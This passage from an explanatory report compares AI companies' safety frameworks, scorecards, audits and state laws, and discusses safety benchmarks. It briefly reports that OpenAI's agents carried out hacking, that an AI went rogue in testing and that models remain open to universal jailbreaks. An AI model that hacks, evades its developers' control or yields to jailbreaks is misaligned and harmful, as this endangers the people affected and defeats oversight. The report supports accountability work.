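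| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | An "appropriate governance function" |
| **Who can overrule them** | The board and an outside trust must also approve if the case leans on comparison with competitors | The board, which has a safety committee | Not specified |
| **Allowance for competitors** | Promises to delay development apply only in certain competitive situations | May relax safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | May consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose |

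All three frameworks make some allowance for competitors. Stelling and colleagues point out that such clauses link the companies' standards, so if one company lowers its standard, the next has a reason to lower its own. But a fixed standard could put a careful company at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the total risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how much can depend on the conditions attached to a promise. Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if others do not. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the model will not make anyone, including teams backed by powerful states, much more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own unconditional plans for that stage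 are mostly activities, such as security research, detailed internal logs and externally reviewed reports.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Roughly, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs.

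The promise doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to. The promise therefore gives the least protection in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest and the public would most want it.

Anthropic decides whether it is ahead, and its board can change the text after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with a role in choosing the board. In July 2026 the company decided that the trigger would not be met if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but something else slowed it down, leaving the overall pace level. Its reason was that the trend would then probably continue and not accelerate. The reasoning is sensible, but this interpretation also requires less of Anthropic, and no outsider had to agree to it.

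### Which promises have become weaker

Comparing two versions of a framework is often more informative than reading one. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026. A reader can look for a "will" that has become a "may", for numbers and named committees that are missing from the later version, and for new references to competitors.

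Anthropic made the best-known retreat from such a promise. Its early policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. It also turned some planned safeguards into industry-wide recommendations, including a security standard meant to stop most hacking operations by leading states. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, first reacted negatively to the change, but its analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

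Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Politicians in Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for future models, since RAND, a research institute, had judged its highest security standard "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports a blunter explanation from an executive, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

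Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure and defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet. This is a fair point in its favour, because outsiders are better informed when a company openly retreats from a promise than when it keeps the wording but makes the promise meaningless.

Whether Anthropic broke its word is disputed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence from inside the company, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the commitments broken, and that some now thought developers' promises were worthless. The defender seems to be right about the text, but that means the promise to pause was never as firm as it sounded, because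 Anthropic could delete it before having to keep it. Even the defender concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. Readers who had checked who could change the policy would have been less surprised.

Google DeepMind changed its framework more quietly. Version 2.0 had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Version 3.0 refers to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and added the clause about competitors. xAI once promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but now says only that it "may notify" them. OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no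 such process in the later version.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may reflect lessons learned, or may affect only the public text. They object that Google DeepMind and xAI didn't explain the changes, so outsiders can't tell learning from backsliding. Anthropic explained its revision at length, which makes it easier both to criticise and to defend.

A company can also do more than it promised. On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic gave up its duty to pause, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Lotz (2026) also reported a delay in training in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the essay that both articles covered, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026)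 described the company's recent actions as first steps towards following the legislation he was proposing, and said he hoped to formalise them over time.

Until Anthropic does so, the pause scores low on the first check. Since April, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks fit. It may also resume at its own discretion, unless one of the competitive situations applies. Anthropic did more in November than the policy alone would have led a reader to expect, but someone who read only the headlines might overestimate how long the pause will last.

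### Grading twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, made the most systematic comparison of what the frameworks commit companies to. They graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups:

- identifying risks, including ones that nobody has yet named;
- analysing them, which includes stating how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it;
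- treating them with security, safeguards and monitoring;
- governance, meaning who decides, who checks and what the company discloses.

A framework's score on each criterion ranged from 0%, if it didn't mention the criterion, to 100%. A moderately good treatment with important gaps scored 50%, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

| | Overall | Identifying | Analysing | Treating | Governance |
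|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| **OpenAI** | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| **Google DeepMind** | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| **Median of all twelve** | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| **Best score on each criterion, combined** | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Of the others, the Emirati company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Microsoft and Amazon 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could verify. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%.

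The totals are low partly because SaferAI took its criteria from an earlier paper that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. Several people who wrote that paper also worked on the grading. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, write its framework, and it disclosed this. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, before the rewrite that removed the pause.

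The 54% in the last row is the most useful number because it doesn't depend on whether the scoring standard is realistic. It is the score a framework would get if it combined the best clauses companies have already published, and it is three times the median. So a company that calls a stronger clause impractical may have to explain why a competitor was willing to write it. The competitor may have had less at stake, though, since a company whose models are well behind the frontier can promise a great deal without expecting to have to act on it.

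The scores measure only the frameworks' text. AI Lab Watch, which also looks at companies' conduct outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind.

### How a law makes a promise binding

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer with annual revenue above $500 million fails to publish a framework or to follow it. That is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit may deter more than the fine does. A company that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification of the kind Stelling and colleagues found missing.

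Zhang and colleagues describe New York's RAISE Act as nearly identical, though it goes further in places, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A December 2025 federal executive order opposed state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress.

Because both states let companies write their own frameworks, a company that promises more risks more fines. The easiest way to limit that risk is to promise less, or to keep ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document, as Anthropic does. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. A company can hardly violate a clause about what it "may" do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI reduces this problem by specifying more of what a framework must contain. Developers that sign it must define risk tiers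 by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached.

SB 53 also comes close to outlawing safetywashing about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Nor may a large developer mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers statements made outside the framework, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview.

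The law has two important limits. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways. A prosecutor also needs a statement specific enough to be false, such as a company's claim that it tested a model for a danger it never tested for. A general claim to take safety seriously is too vague to qualify.

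Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, described it as the first state law to do so. But if auditors compare a company only with its own framework, a vague framework will still be easy to satisfy.

### Suing over the word "safe"

A company can be liable for a safety claim even where no AI law applies. States generally forbid businesses to deceive customers about their products, and attorneys general can sue those that do. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave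 dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

No court has yet upheld these allegations. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

The suits concern harm to individual users, which SB 53's ban on misleading statements mostly doesn't cover. They may also be easier to prove than a claim about catastrophe, since a court can read what a chatbot wrote to a teenager. The states will probably have most trouble with the claim of safety itself, because American courts often treat general boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable customer would rely on, and penalise only specific claims. A company therefore takes less legal risk by calling its product safe than by stating exactly what it has tested. If the states win, calling a product safe without evidence will become riskier,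 and companies will have less reason to prefer vague claims.

### Where close reading misleads

A precise promise can still be trivial. Anthropic undertakes to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and an auditor could quickly confirm that it had done so, however alarming the reports were. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their grades have the same weakness, since a company can earn a good mark for a clearly defined threshold that is too high to catch anything dangerous.

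Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a more useful goal. The company aimed to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find them. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and promised a report comparing the two sets of findings. It then announced that it had reached the goal on 6 October 2026. The act, the date and the test are clear, and such testing could plausibly make a model safer. But Anthropic judged its own success, and it describes roadmap goals as public targets, not hard commitments. Judged strictly by the six questions, this goal does worse than a binding duty to circulate a report to 200 people.

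A company can have honest reasons for keeping a promise vague. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months. It later extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it decided that the threshold was too low. On biology, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. A company that had promised to act on a fixed score might have stopped for no good reason, or carried on because the score was technically below the limit.

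Flexibility is dangerous because a company can relax its standards a little at a time, with each step looking reasonable. Zhang and colleagues reported that METR's policy director feared this "frog-boiling" effect when Anthropic gave up its fixed thresholds.

Nobody yet knows exactly which test result should stop a release, so a company has some excuse for being vague about that. It has less excuse for failing to name the person who will decide, give someone independent the power to object, or explain each change to the text. These steps don't require a scientific breakthrough, and banks and nuclear operators have done such things for decades. In the SaferAI grading, these governance clauses had the highest combined best score, 75%, and the widest gap between that score and the median. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for involving internal auditors.

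## Second check: whether the promise was carried out

Once outsiders know what a company promised, they can look for evidence that the company did it. Companies rarely make this easy, because they announce their promises prominently but scatter the evidence across technical reports, blog posts and help pages, if they publish it at all.

The best example to copy is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, then looked for public evidence on each question for 16 companies. The average company earned 53% of the available points.

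### The promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies followed through. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

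| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Help people identify AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society and empower safety teams | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about dangers with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
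| Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The commitments didn't cover every model, a gap the first check would have caught. The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and anything else then on the market. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues judged each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, which was practical but may have included some models the commitments didn't strictly cover.

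### One commitment, step by step

The commitment to protect model weights shows how the method works. Wang and colleagues took three phrases from the White House text, made each into a question, and set out what evidence would earn the point. They then searched for that evidence. For OpenAI, the result was as follows:

| What the company promised | What counted as evidence | What OpenAI had published | Point |
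|---|---|---|---|
| To keep the weights "in an appropriately secure environment" | Security controls specific to the weights, since general cloud security did not count | It had created secure research environments that protect the weights | 1 |
| To run "a robust insider threat detection program" | A programme that covers its models or AI services | Nothing that the researchers could find | 0 |
| To limit access to people "whose job function requires it" | Limits on access to the weights, and not only to data or code | It had built a service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights | 1 |

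OpenAI therefore scored two out of three, or 67%. The criteria were strict. Salesforce got no point for selling insider threat detection to its customers, because nothing indicated that it used the service to protect its own AI.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 items, recording a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. About half of the final marks were points, and two people marking at random in that proportion would agree about half the time, so 76% is less impressive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. It is hard to decide whether a company has kept a promise of "protecting children" if it didn't specify how.

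They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored press reports, leaks and outside analyses. They read each company's main documents, then used an AI search tool to find others they had missed. Using only company-published evidence is fair to the companies, because each one controls its own score by choosing what to publish. But a company could also earn a point by describing its own conduct, even if the description was inaccurate.

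### What the scores were

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would presumably have advertised anyway. Very few met the more demanding requirements. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority.

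The most widely quoted result concerns the security of model weights. In their summary, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% and eleven companies with no points, but their detailed tables show an average of 23% and ten companies with no points. The figures differ because Palantir gets a zero in the summary but full marks by default in the tables, as it doesn't seem to develop frontier models. The result is poor either way, since no other company earned all three points.

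Default points raised other scores too. The 92% for identifying AI-generated content is high partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. The average was 84% among the eight companies that do make them. Seven of Palantir's 14 points in the detailed tables were for promises that didn't apply to it. Leaving such questions out of a company's total would have been better. Anthropic got four default points, and this change would lower its score only from 80% to 77%.

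### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. The company may have done nothing, done the work without disclosing it, or published a description too vague to count. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish any evidence, so only doing nothing would break a promise.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the security of model weights, because a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. But at least one model developer had published evidence on each of the three questions. Anthropic, for instance, had disclosed that it had an insider risk programme. Other companies could probably disclose as much without making theft easier.

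A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though it encrypts its platforms in a way that hides the sexual exploitation of children. Companies can mark themselves even more generously. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond what was already public.

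Someone repeating the exercise could use four marks instead of two: "shown", "contradicted", "no public evidence", and "not applicable". xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 would be marked "contradicted", although xAI disputes that its limit on lying applied to that model. Most of the zeros for weight security would become "no public evidence", which is a reason to ask the company for evidence. Only "contradicted" is a good basis for accusing a company of breaking its word.

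The study also can't show what the companies would have done if they had never made the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores were good partly because the White House approached companies that were already doing what it wanted. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to know what the companies did before July 2023 and compare them with similar companies that never signed, as the studies of the chemical industry compared members and non-members of Responsible Care. As a simpler improvement, Wang and colleagues suggested that companies report after six months on what they had done about each commitment and what they had changed. They also recommended that other companies copy Anthropic, which already had a web page matching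 its actions to its commitments.

### The newest scorecard

Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise for the 2023 commitments, but other groups grade AI companies regularly. The most prominent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The latest edition, published in July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and answers to a company survey up to 3 June, and seven reviewers then gave each company a grade from A to F in each area. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The final grades are averages, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

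The reviewers are well qualified but not neutral. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. They also include Sneha Revanur, whose organisation Encode campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger, who called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". The institute is also a campaign group. The grades may still be right, but a panel like this is likely to be hard on the companies.

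These are the grades of the top three companies, as given in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary and by Axios:

| Area (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C- |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C |
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ |
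| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D |
| **Overall** | **C+** | **C** | **C** |

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall. The underlying scores were 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), which cautions that they don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

Unlike Wang and colleagues' study, the index rates how good a company's safety practices are, so a company that promised little and kept its word could still fail. For this check, the written findings are more useful than the letter grades. The reviewers concluded, for example, that reassuring statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

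### Do scorecards reward paperwork?

Critics often say that scorecards reward companies for publishing documents, and the index gives this some support. All three leading companies did best on sharing information and worst on existential safety, which concerns their plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. A good grade in one area can make up for a bad grade in another. Anthropic's overall grade would be about a C- if it depended only on risk assessment and existential safety.

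Meta, for example, was among the companies with some of the worst possible grades on existential safety in the December 2025 edition, according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025). In July 2026 it failed that area again but rose from sixth place overall to fourth. The institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework and with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. The bounties could make its models safer, but the extra detail in the framework might change nothing.

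The institute also lists ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". For Mistral and the three Chinese companies, the first suggestion is to publish a full safety framework. A company could do that in a month without changing any of its models. Wang and colleagues' scoring also favours publishing, since seven of their 30 questions were about public reports and only three were about protecting model weights.

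Even so, it makes sense to reward disclosure, because outsiders can't do the second check if companies publish nothing. The reviewers also sometimes looked beyond the documents. They thought Meta's written policy on whistleblowers was reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising Meta. The grades are probably a decent guide to which companies give outsiders something to check, but a much weaker guide to whose models are safest.

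The July grades also leave out most of that summer's incidents, because the evidence stopped on 3 June. The missing incidents include the hacking by OpenAI's agents that NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes.

### Which evidence to trust

The underlying evidence is a better check on a single promise than a scorecard. The kinds of evidence below are listed roughly from most to least reliable, but the order can vary by case. For example, an employee's account backed by a dated email is more reliable than a vague company report.

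The best evidence comes from outside evaluators who had real access to the model and the company's records and were free to publish what they found. Few outsiders have had both that access and the freedom to publish. Some developers let outside groups test a model briefly before release. This can confirm that tests took place, but usually not what the company did with the results.

Statements for which a company can face legal penalties come next, such as claims about catastrophic risk under California's SB 53. However, lawyers will draft such statements narrowly. A sentence like "we evaluated the model for biological risks" could describe either a month of laboratory trials or an afternoon of multiple-choice questions.

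Dated documents are the easiest evidence for an outsider to use. The main ones are system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models to describe their tests and known dangers. A company can leave embarrassing findings out of its own system card, but the dates are hard to dispute. If a company promised to publish its safety tests before each release, anyone can compare the date on the system card with the date of the release. Saving a copy on the day the card is published helps, because companies often remove or replace old pages, as Wang and colleagues found.

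Incident reports are good evidence that something went wrong, especially when the victim confirms it, but weaker evidence that a company broke a promise. The hacking by OpenAI's agents shows that its safeguards failed. But OpenAI might have run every test it had promised, in which case the tests were inadequate and the failure belongs under the third check. An investigator would need records from before the incident to know whether OpenAI ran the tests.

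### What insiders can tell outsiders

Employees can know things that no published document contains, but outsiders often can't verify what they say. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, is an example. He had spent three and a half years there and was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Few people were better placed to know whether those reports matched what the company had done.

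Robinson explained his resignation in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), but argued that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He thought that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company moved too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. A week later, he told Simon that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

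OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin noted that in the same week OpenAI had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that failed the company's own safety tests.

Robinson's criticism is credible, especially because he also praised his colleagues. Someone settling a score would probably have been less kind. But he mainly criticised a lack of care. A hurried culture makes a company more likely to skip something it promised to do, but doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any particular thing. OpenAI's reply has a similar weakness, because it described improvements that were under way but gave outsiders little they could use to check his claim about the pace of its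 launches. The shelved launch is better evidence for the company because it is a specific decision that outsiders could see.

A second dispute that month is harder to judge. Three other former employees told NPR that OpenAI had fired them on pretexts, to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Each side has an interest in its own version, and both versions could be partly true if the employees broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less outspoken. Without the dismissal records or sworn testimony, an outsider has no good way to decide.

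The former employees also worried that OpenAI might go back on a recent safety commitment, and the company said it hadn't abandoned the commitment. This part of the dispute is easier to check, because anyone can save the text of the commitment now and compare it with what OpenAI does later.

An insider's account is more credible if the person worked on the thing they describe, gives names, dates or documents, and is backed up by others who report the same thing independently. Resigning means giving something up, so it is some evidence of sincerity for both Robinson and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September. But a sincere person can be mistaken about risks, or know only one part of a large company.

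An absence of complaints also doesn't show that a company kept its promise. Employees may stay quiet because they own shares in the company, have signed agreements not to criticise it, or hope to work elsewhere in the industry. If working with outside researchers can get someone fired, as the three former employees allege, fewer people will do it, and the public will hear less from the staff who know most.

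### What makes an auditor independent

A good audit could answer many of the questions that scorecards and insiders leave open. An auditor could inspect a company's insider threat programme and publish a yes or no without revealing the defences to thieves. For the companies that scored zero on weight security, that would replace "no public evidence" with an answer. But "audit" can mean anything from a thorough investigation to a friendly visit, and the reviewers for the AI Safety Index complained that the leading developers' frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. An outsider can judge an audit by four conditions.

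The auditor needs access to the company's internal documents and staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only type questions into a model and read its answers will miss a good deal. With access to the model's inner workings they could attack it more effectively, and with access to internal documents they could see how the company built and tested it. The documents matter most for the second check, because to learn whether a company acted on its test results, an auditor has to see the results, the date managers received them and what the managers decided. The auditor should also be able to interview staff without their bosses present.

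**Payment** affects what auditors report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the best evidence, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

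The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the quality of an AI company's safety work. But that seems to make the choice of auditor more important for AI, because a lenient auditor is less likely to be caught. A regulator could collect fees from developers and assign the auditors, so that no auditor depends on pleasing a client.

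An auditor also needs **freedom to publish**. A company that can edit or suppress reports can make its record look better than it is by publishing only the good ones. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a model's knowledge of pathogens could be dangerous. The auditor could decide independently which of these details to withhold and still publish its overall conclusion, whatever it is. Researchers who haven't been hired by a company face a related problem. Wang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Longpre and colleagues, who argued that AI companies' policies discourage outsiders from reporting flaws, partly because researchers fear legal action for testing a system without permission.

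Lastly, the auditor needs the **power to report failure** to somebody who can act on it. Publishing the failure may embarrass a company, but it can't stop a release. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the industry's own inspectors got results only after the federal regulator intervened. An AI auditor would likewise need a way to report to a regulator, and protection from being dismissed for doing so. A company's own board is a weaker substitute, because its members share the company's interest in releasing the model.

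Few audits of AI companies are likely to meet all four conditions soon, but outsiders can ask about each one before they accept an audit as evidence. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the White House Accord also relies on outside auditors. If a company says it passed an audit but doesn't disclose who chose the auditor, what the auditor saw and who controlled the report, that is only slightly better evidence than the company's own word.

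## Third check: whether the measure lowers the risk

Even if an auditor confirms that a company ran every safety test it promised, the tests may not have protected anyone. Under Responsible Care, a chemical firm could meet its duty to cut waste by saving office paper, which would have done little for people living near the plant. To find a means-ends gap like this, an outsider needs some idea of how the measure is supposed to prevent harm.

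It helps to write that idea down as a chain and look for the link most likely to break. Take a developer that tests its new models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The test prevents an attack only if every link holds:

1. The test covers the help an attacker would need.
2. The model behaves in the test as it would in real use.
3. Managers respond to a bad result by adding safeguards or holding the model back.
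4. The safeguards withstand people who try to get round them.
5. The attacker can't get the same help elsewhere, such as from a competitor's model.

Some invented numbers show why the weakest link matters most. Suppose the second link has a 30% chance of holding and each of the others has a 95% chance. If the links fail independently, the whole chain holds about 24% of the time. Raising one of the strong links to 99% increases that to only 25%, but raising the weak link to 60% increases it to 49%. A company could therefore report real improvements for years without lowering the risk much. Real links aren't independent, and a safeguard that eventually fails may still delay an attacker, so the arithmetic is only a guide to which links to examine.

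The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested the fourth link by trying to break it. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's experts took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, although every system they tested remained vulnerable. How much it lowers the risk depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. Several hours of skilled work would put off a curious teenager but not a group that had spent months planning an attack.

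### What safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring models. Developers sometimes cite rising scores on safety benchmarks as evidence that their models are becoming safer. But a model that has become more capable overall may answer more ethics questions correctly without behaving any better.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a paper that shares its title with Scholl's essay, measured how common this was. They first needed one number for each model's general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. A model's capability score is then a weighted sum:

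capability score of model *i* = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂

Here *B*ᵢ₁ is model *i*'s rescaled score on the first benchmark, and *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight. The weights, together called the first principal component, spread the models' totals as widely as possible while the squares of the weights add up to 1. Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at medicine too, so the total alone accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores.

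The next step was to compare the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When no models tie, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The number of models is *n*, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. Here is an example with five imaginary models:

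| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability rank** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Rank on an ethics quiz** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **Rank on a jailbreak test** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

On the ethics quiz, only B and C differ from their capability ranks, by one place each. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the jailbreak test, the differences are 2, 3, 2, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. Anyone who knew the models' capability could have predicted the quiz ranking almost exactly, but not which model was hardest to jailbreak. Five models are too few for a real study, since two random orders would give 0.9 or more about once in 24 tries.

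These are some of the results for the real benchmarks, scored so that higher always means safer:

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | ρ with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
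| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

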